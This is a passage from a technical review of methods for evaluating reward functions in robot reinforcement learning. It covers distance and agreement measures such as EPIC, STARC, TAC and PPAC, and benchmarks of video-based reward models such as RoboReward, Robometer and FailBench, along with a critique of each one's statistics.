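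P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. With 8 agreements, 2 disagreements and no ties, TAC is (8 − 2) / √(10 × 10), or 0.6. Adding two pairs tied only under the reward would lower it to 6 / √(12 × 10), or 0.55.

Without ties, TAC is preference accuracy on a different scale. An accuracy of 80% gives a TAC of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. TAC therefore misses the same problems that preference accuracy does. Policies trained on the Itch Scratching reward from Tien's group nearly always failed, yet that reward would have a TAC of about 0.86.

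TAC can also compare mixtures of outcomes, which reveals some errors that comparisons of single recordings miss. In an example from the paper, a reward gives a car 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Everyone agrees with that order, but a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4 points, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, which most people would prefer. The reward then matches people's preferences on five of the six pairs formed from these four options, giving a TAC of 0.67.

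The two trajectories in each pair need to start from the same state or the same distribution of starting states. Potential shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return, so it can reverse the order of trajectories with different starts. Clips cut from the middle of episodes, as in most preference learning, usually don't meet this condition.

In a user study, 11 people with experience in reinforcement learning repeatedly chose between two rewards for a small grid game about finding food and water. They had a supposed expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. They chose the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without TAC and 93% with it (p = 0.01). The 41% gain reported in the abstract is relative. The study provides little evidence about human preferences because the researchers produced the "expert" ranking with the same measure they used to score the policies.

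### Training a reward to agree with the ranking

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used real human preferences in a second study. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The preferences came from one of the researchers, who had chosen the better landing in 148 pairs of clips. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when participants saw their TAC score, and in 20% when they didn't (p = 0.042). The group that didn't see the score had only five people. Its average and standard error were both 0.20, which would fit one person whose reward always worked and four whose rewards never did.

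Even with TAC, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, so the researchers also trained rewards to maximize the coefficient automatically. Training needs a smooth function, and a count of agreements changes in jumps. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the count with the average of

y × tanh(α × (R(A) − R(B)))

where y is 1 if the person prefers A and −1 if the person prefers B, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. A large α makes it close to a simple count.

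Soft-TAC responds less to badly misranked pairs than the Bradley-Terry loss does. If the learned return of the rejected clip is 10 points higher than the preferred clip's, the Bradley-Terry loss is about 10 and keeps growing with the gap. The Soft-TAC loss, which is 1 minus the average above, levels off at 2, so the pair has little effect on training. This helps if the pair was mislabeled, but it slows the correction if the label was right and the learned reward is badly wrong.

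In Lunar Lander, rewards trained with Soft-TAC led to 70% success, compared with 50% for the Bradley-Terry loss, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.29). Neither Reacher nor Hopper showed a significant difference. Soft-TAC had a clear advantage in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, with an average best lap of 270.7 seconds compared with 277.7. The preferences in that test were based on lap times rather than human judgments.

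With a large α, any reward that orders every training pair correctly gets a perfect Soft-TAC score, even if the gaps between its returns are wrong, as with the cup rewards of 10, 1 and 0. Once researchers have trained a reward to maximize TAC on a set of comparisons, a high TAC on that set is no longer independent evidence that the reward is good.

### Ranking policies automatically

At the AAAI conference in 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, presented a way to get a finer ranking from simple comparisons. It assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one expert policy and all rejected ones from one worse policy. The method, PPAC (Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient), has five steps:

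1. Estimate from the preferred trajectories how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards.
2. Train a policy to copy the rejected trajectories.
3. Shift this policy gradually towards the better actions, and save versions along the way. In theory, each is better than the last.
4. Run the saved policies and rank them by their average return under the reward being tested.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between this order and the order in which the method produced the policies. It is 1 if they match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9.

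The method trains policies only once and can then score any number of rewards. Wang's group tested it with five hand-made rewards on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, where an agent in a grid has to find a key and open a door to reach its goal.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with potential shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
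| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

PPAC distinguished the rewards much better than TAC did. But TAC used trajectories from only two policies, an expert and a mediocre one, and even a flawed reward can separate those. The TAC paper recommends ranking qualitatively different behaviours, so a more varied set might have narrowed the gap. STARC also did badly here. In HalfCheetah, it estimated a distance of 0.67 for the shaped true reward, where the correct distance is 0, and 0.25 for the reward with a small bonus.

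The score of −0.94 for a constant reward in DoorKey probably reflects episode length. Better policies reach the goal sooner, so they collect a positive constant for fewer steps. A negative constant would then score close to +0.94, although it contains no information about keys or doors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score applies only to situations in the recorded trajectories, and that PPAC becomes unreliable with too few recordings to estimate the expert's values. They didn't test any learned rewards.

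### What each method requires

| Method | True reward | Environment's dynamics | Human judgments | What researchers must choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yes | No | No | Test steps |
| DARD | Yes | A model, which can be learned | No | Test steps |
| STARC | Yes | Sampled steps | No | A fixed policy and how to measure size |
| TAC | No | No | A ranking or comparisons | Trajectories to compare |
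| PPAC | No | A place to run the saved policies | Comparisons of expert and worse behaviour | Number of policies |

A benchmark designer with a trustworthy true reward can use EPIC if the environment may change and DARD or STARC if it won't. Someone with a real robot and no true reward can only use TAC or PPAC. TAC is much easier to use, since PPAC requires running a series of deliberately mediocre policies, which could be dangerous near people.

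A learned reward can be scored with only limited access to the true reward. Gleave's group suggest training a substitute on a very large set of human data and measuring other rewards against it. If the substitute is within 0.05 of the true reward and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the substitute, the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward. But measuring how far the substitute is from the true reward still requires some access to the true reward.

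### Should anyone care about more than behaviour?

For someone who only wants a working robot, these distances may be the wrong measure. A large distance may come from situations the robot will never encounter, and a small one can miss an error that makes the robot fail, as it did for the Mirage reward when the distance was computed on random movements.

This objection holds for the finished robot, since a reward distance can't replace testing it. The objection is weaker when a policy fails and researchers need to know whether to collect more preferences or fix the training, and weakest when people want to reuse the reward, as the two IRL rewards in the maze show.

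The two approaches also work well together. After training a policy on the learned reward, researchers can add its behaviour to the steps or trajectories on which they compare rewards. Training leads the policy towards behaviour that the learned reward scores suspiciously highly, and the comparison shows whether those scores are wrong. Random movements alone would miss much of this behaviour.

### Why robot papers seldom report these measures

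In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) say the most popular way to evaluate a reward is to score policies trained on it by the true reward, though their own paper is an exception. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text, to reward a simulated humanoid for poses such as kneeling. These poses had no true reward, so a person labelled images as showing the pose or not, and the researchers calculated EPIC distances between CLIP's rewards and the labels. The distances matched policy performance well. Image labels were enough because the task was only to hold a pose, but they couldn't show whether a robot moves gently.

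Experiments on physical robots probably leave these measures out because they lack a true reward. That doesn't explain their absence in simulation, where a true reward often exists and EPIC takes little compute. Gleave's group calculated a rough EPIC distance for a simple task in 17 seconds. But simulated rewards can be poor standards, as Meta-World's V1 reward is for some tasks, and a learned reward could be close to V1 but far from V2.

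DARD is also harder to use when the reward depends on images, because it then needs a model that predicts what the camera will see after each action. Wulfe's group leave this to future work. Habit probably matters too. Authors need to compare their method with published success rates, and a distance of 0.06 means little to a reader who has never seen one for that task. Publishing learned rewards along with policies would at least let others calculate the distances later.

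## How well do video-based reward models judge robots?

Video-based reward models rank complete attempts at a task well enough to pick out the better ones, but they are less reliable at deciding whether a single attempt succeeded and at giving credit step by step. Such a model takes a video of a robot and the task instruction as input and outputs a judgment such as "success" or "60% done". Most build on a vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that processes both images and text, and their developers intend them to work for many tasks and robots. Because the developers publish these models for reuse, other researchers can test the reward itself, which rarely happens with a reward learned for a single task.

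### Different outputs need different tests

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts 114 methods by the question each one answers. The last column gives a test that would suit each kind.

| Kind | Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Did the robot succeed, or is it about to fail? | Share of successes and of failures recognized |
| Absolute progress | How much of the task is done? | Whether the score falls when the robot undoes its work |
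| Relative | Which attempt is better? | Agreement with people's choices |
| Temporal value | What stage is this, and what can the robot still achieve? | Comparison with what happens next |
| Hybrid | Several of these | A separate test for each output |

Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf and stops with the mug just above the shelf. The correct score is 0 for success and perhaps 0.9 for progress. This attempt should rank above one in which the robot never picked up the mug. The expected return depends on the policy, since one policy may usually finish from that position while another usually freezes. All of these answers can be numbers between 0 and 1, so it is easy to test a model against the wrong quantity.

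How good a reward model needs to be also depends on what it is used for. Choosing the best of ten recordings only requires the model to rank them correctly, while stopping a robot when it has finished requires the model to recognize success at the right moment. Training a policy is the most demanding use, because training steers the policy toward behaviour that the model overrates.

### RoboReward makes failures out of successes

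Large collections of robot recordings consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model can learn little from them about what failure looks like. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, and complete failure if it was to clean the pot. The researchers also cut successful videos short, so that the robot never finishes, and added recordings from RoboArena, which include real failures scored by people.

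RoboReward gives a whole attempt a grade from 1, for no relevant change, to 5, for meeting every requirement. A 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement. Lee's group tested 22 models on 2,831 attempts whose grades people had checked. The larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 grades on average, compared with 0.691 for GPT-5 mini and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics.

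This test favours RoboReward because many of the failures in it were made by the same relabelling and cutting as the model's training data. When the researchers trained their smaller model without generated failures, its average error on the whole benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On the RoboArena recordings, which contain real failures, the error was 0.806 with generated failures and 0.797 without them. Training on generated failures therefore greatly improved the model's scoring of other generated failures, but had no measurable benefit on real ones. RoboArena uses only one type of robot, so the generated failures might still help with real failures on other robots.

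To find out whether accuracy matters for training, Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated Robomimic tasks, using versions of a reward model from different stages of its training. They found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the policy's performance. This is more encouraging than the results of Tien's group, whose rewards ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly and still produced failing policies. One possible reason is that the policies in the Robomimic experiment had already learned from demonstrations, so they were less likely to try behaviour that the reward model scored incorrectly. The reward models tested included an untrained one, so the experiment shows that a much worse reward leads to a worse policy, but a gap as small as the one between RoboReward and GPT-5 mini might make no difference.

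The researchers then improved a policy on a real WidowX arm with three different rewards. The table shows success in 20 attempts:

| Reward | Open a drawer | Put a toy monkey on a towel |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10% | 5% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% | 10% |
| RoboReward 8B | 80% | 50% |
| Human judgment | 90% | 75% |

RoboReward clearly helped on both tasks. On the drawer task, RoboReward and human judgment differed by only two attempts, too few to tell whether the human reward was better. Lee's group also point out that the two reward models ranked in the same order as on the benchmark, but with only two models, that would happen half the time by chance.

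### Robometer learns from comparisons

Real failures are plentiful but hard to grade. If a robot picks up a cup, drops it and picks it up again, the robot's progress at each moment is unclear. Saying that a successful attempt was better is much easier. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to train on failures that nobody has graded. Its training set has over a million recordings, covering 21 kinds of robot as well as human hands.

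Training minimizes the sum of three losses. The progress loss teaches the model that frame *t* of a successful demonstration with T frames has a progress of *t*/T. The success loss teaches it to recognize the moment of completion. The comparison loss teaches it which of two recordings better fits the instruction, using three kinds of pairs:

- a success and a failure at the same task, or two attempts that got different distances
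- a recording of the right task and one of another task, which also gets a progress of zero
- a successful recording and a copy that runs partly or wholly backwards

The model always sees eight frames from each recording in a pair, so it can't use length as a clue to quality.

The main test used 976 recordings from three institutions, none of which were in the training data of any model compared. For each task, the researchers checked whether the final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which equals the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient when there are no ties. Robometer scored 0.64 in the results table (0.66 in the text). If there are no ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs were in the right order. The better of the two RoboReward models scored 0.50.

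Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's data. About a third of its lead therefore came from the method and the rest from the larger dataset. RoboReward was also at a disadvantage because it uses only five grades. Two attempts with the same grade count as a tie, which adds nothing to τ even if one was slightly better.

In training on a real arm, Robometer raised the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, from 20% to 85% in up to 45 minutes. RoboReward raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Each rate again comes from 20 attempts. The reward model also determined when an attempt ended. RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. Part of Robometer's advantage may therefore come from better detection of when to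 stop, which RoboReward's end-of-attempt grades were not designed for.

### Scores that follow the clock

Many papers test progress scores by calculating the correlation between frames' scores and their positions in successful videos. A perfect result is 1. However, a score based only on elapsed time, *t*/T, would also get 1, because it rises steadily whatever the robot does. It would also give a failed attempt the maximum score at the end.

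A better model can even score lower than the clock on this test. Suppose a robot drops a cup, picks it up again and then finishes the task. The video is a success, but real progress falls when the cup falls. A model whose progress estimate also falls at that point gets a lower frame-order score than the clock.

Robometer's results show that frame-order correlation can miss large differences between reward models. A version trained only on progress had a correlation of 0.93, and the full version, which also trained on comparisons and failures, had 0.94. But the full version's ranking score was 0.64, compared with 0.31 for the progress-only version, and its average gap between the final scores of successes and failures was four times as large (0.32 compared with 0.08).

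Developers have tried several ways to stop models from judging progress by how much time has passed. GVL, which asks a VLM to estimate progress, shows it the frames in random order. Robometer's backwards recordings have a similar purpose, since the task is undone in them as time passes.

To measure the problem, Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K, a set of 1,117 videos of real robots. People labelled which conditions of the task hold at each moment and whether the camera can show them. The benchmark looks for four kinds of mistake:

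- crediting movement that has no effect, such as a gripper closing on air
- crediting a result that breaks the instruction, such as the right object in the wrong place
- continuing to give credit after the robot has undone its work
- giving a confident judgment when the camera can't see the outcome

For each kind, the benchmark pairs cases that should get different answers. A model must order the two cases correctly or report that the evidence is insufficient, but it doesn't have to give a particular number. The same videos can therefore test models that produce different kinds of output.

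Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good recordings and filter out bad ones. Step-by-step scores tracked how an attempt usually unfolds more closely than the actual state of the task, and no model flagged that the view needed to judge the attempt was missing. RoboReward was good at filtering completed attempts but the worst at detecting when a robot undid its work. That makes it reasonable for choosing demonstrations to copy, but used as a step-by-step reward, such a score could encourage a robot to keep moving its gripper towards the bowl after the block has fallen out.

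Even a perfectly accurate progress score can be a bad reward. If the robot receives its current progress as a reward at every step, it can earn more by hovering near the goal until time runs out than by finishing, as in the earlier loitering example. Rewarding the change in progress instead removes this incentive. A paper therefore needs to report both the score's accuracy and how the score was turned into a reward.

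### How often is the verdict wrong?

A yes-or-no verdict avoids the problem of partial progress, but models often get it wrong. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The models were scored by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognizes, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.50.

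The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, so about one in four of its verdicts was wrong. Models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. On a set of precise assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether a part is fully seated, none scored above 0.60. RoboReward 8B averaged 0.62, although answering yes-or-no questions isn't quite what it was trained to do. Robometer was not tested.

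Balanced accuracy makes a large difference for RoboFAC-7B, one of the specialized detectors. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the attempts were failures. On FailBench's 60 attempts from the same source, half of them successes, it labeled all 30 failures correctly but also labeled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, giving it a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

All five specialized detectors, including RoboReward, scored lower than the general models they were built from. The difference was at most 0.003 for two of them but larger for RoboReward, whose base model scored 0.675. Specialized training apparently made some detectors better on their own data and worse on other data.

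Wrong verdicts also make policies look more alike. Suppose a judge correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time then appears to succeed 55.4% of the time, and one that succeeds 70% of the time appears to succeed 60.8%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.4, and reliably detecting it takes about 1,300 trials of each policy instead of 356. This assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both policies. If one policy's failures look more like successes, the judge could rate the worse policy higher no matter how many trials are run.

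Cropping the video helped a little. Navasardyan's group had Gemini 3 Flash find the part of the picture that would show the outcome, without telling it the answer, and then judge only that part. Average balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 points. The model corrected 223 verdicts but changed 160 correct ones to wrong.

### Does a better judge train a better policy?

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, independently tested Robometer on four sets of simulated LIBERO tasks. Robometer had an advantage because its training data included LIBERO. The researchers compared its verdicts with the true outcomes of about 10,000 attempts per set. They then used the verdicts to train policies inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each action, and measured the policies' success in the LIBERO simulator.

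The table shows the two sets in which Robometer's accuracy differed most. F1 is high only if a judge identifies most of the successes and is usually right when it reports a success.

| | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's F1 score | 94.6% | 13.4% |
| Policy's gain, world model without data from these tasks | 3.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Policy's gain, world model with ten demonstrations | 18.4 points | 1.0 point |

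On the Goal tasks, Robometer recognized only 8.9% of the successes, and 72.5% of the attempts it called successful had failed. As one would expect, the policy gained almost nothing on these tasks with the better world model. The other world model gave the opposite result. It had never seen the objects in the Object tasks and predicted them badly, so an accurate reward model was scoring unrealistic videos.

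Wang and colleagues attribute the small gains on the Goal tasks to poor judgments by Robometer, but their results only partly support this. Robometer was also less accurate on the Spatial tasks than on the Object tasks, yet the policy with the better world model gained 18.4 points on each. A reward model's accuracy on real videos can matter less than the quality of the videos it scores during training.

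Qwen3-VL, a general model without any robot training, was about as useful as Robometer. Averaged over the four sets, policies trained with Qwen3-VL succeeded in 49.4% of attempts in one world model and 54.5% in the other. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded in 50.6% and 53.2%, respectively.

### Describing the video before judging it

Some wrong verdicts may occur because the instruction biases the model toward the outcome it describes. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded pixel changes between frames, so any movement counted as progress. Navasardyan's group noticed a similar tendency in the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it. It often identified the doubtful point, such as whether a toy was in a drawer or just at its edge, and then answered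 "success" without settling it. They read only a small share of the errors and did not measure how often this happened.

D&A (Describe and Assess) separates what happened from what should have happened:

1. A VLM lists the objects in the scene, including ones that don't matter for the task.
2. The VLM describes the video using this list, without seeing the instruction.
3. In a separate request, the VLM reads the instruction and the description. It writes down what the scene would look like if the robot had succeeded, then scores each moment against that criterion.

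In the shirt example, the VLM would first describe the robot as having folded the shirt, then, in the second request, judge that this doesn't match an unfolded one. The method needs no extra training, so it can use any new VLM immediately. Memmel's group report that D&A with Gemini 3 Flash matched Robometer and RoboReward on three benchmarks, including one from each of those projects, and that with GPT-6 Astra it came first on all three. They also report higher success with D&A than with other reward models in three real-robot experiments.

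D&A's weak point is that its later judgment can't recover details the description leaves out, such as a peg sticking out of its hole by two millimetres. D&A might therefore help least on the assembly tasks that were hardest in FailBench. It also describes the whole video at once, so in this form it can't stop a robot in the middle of an attempt.

### Behaviour that people reject

People care about more than whether a robot finishes its task. In a test described in *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), a robot was instructed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It lifted the lid but knocked the bowl. Three reward models, GVL, ReWiND and Robo-Dopamine, still gave it high rewards. In another video, a robot poured some nuts beside the plate, and the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

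The researchers also compared the three models with human scores from RoboArena. On pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs the same way people did. On tool-use tasks, such as wiping a whiteboard, agreement was 52% to 62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring. Tian and colleagues added up the rewards from all the steps of a video. If a model gives a progress score at every step, a slow failure can get a higher total than a quick success. Comparing final scores as well would have shown how much this matters. Adding up the rewards would not explain the results for the lid and the nuts, where the rewards stayed high or rose during the mistake itself.

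Tian's group blame the shortage of recorded failures, which researchers usually discard. GVL's judgments agreed better with people's when it was shown a few videos of real failures before judging a new attempt. This supports their explanation for GVL but doesn't show how many failures a model would need in order to judge tool use well.

### Training against a fixed judge

Liang, Lin and colleagues cite a study called CriticHack, which found that training a policy on a frozen reward model can increase both task success and the number of failures in which the robot handles the wrong object.

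Success and wrong-object rates can rise together if the reward model recognizes a good grasp but is less sensitive to which object the robot has grasped. Suppose that, before training, a robot picks up the right object in 40% of attempts, the wrong one in 10%, and nothing in the rest. After training, both rates are 20 points higher, at 60% and 30%. In a kitchen, the second policy could be worse, because adding the wrong ingredient to a dish does more harm than fetching nothing. The usual success rate would show only the improvement, so papers that use such a model for training should report wrong-object failures separately.

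Wang's group added a check against false successes in the world model. When the judge reports a success, the world model regenerates the video from the same actions with different random noise. If the judge then reports a failure, the attempt doesn't count. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, this raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3% in one world model and from 54.5% to 57.1% in the other. The check catches successes that depend on the random noise in one video, but it would miss an error the judge makes consistently, such as accepting the wrong object in both videos.
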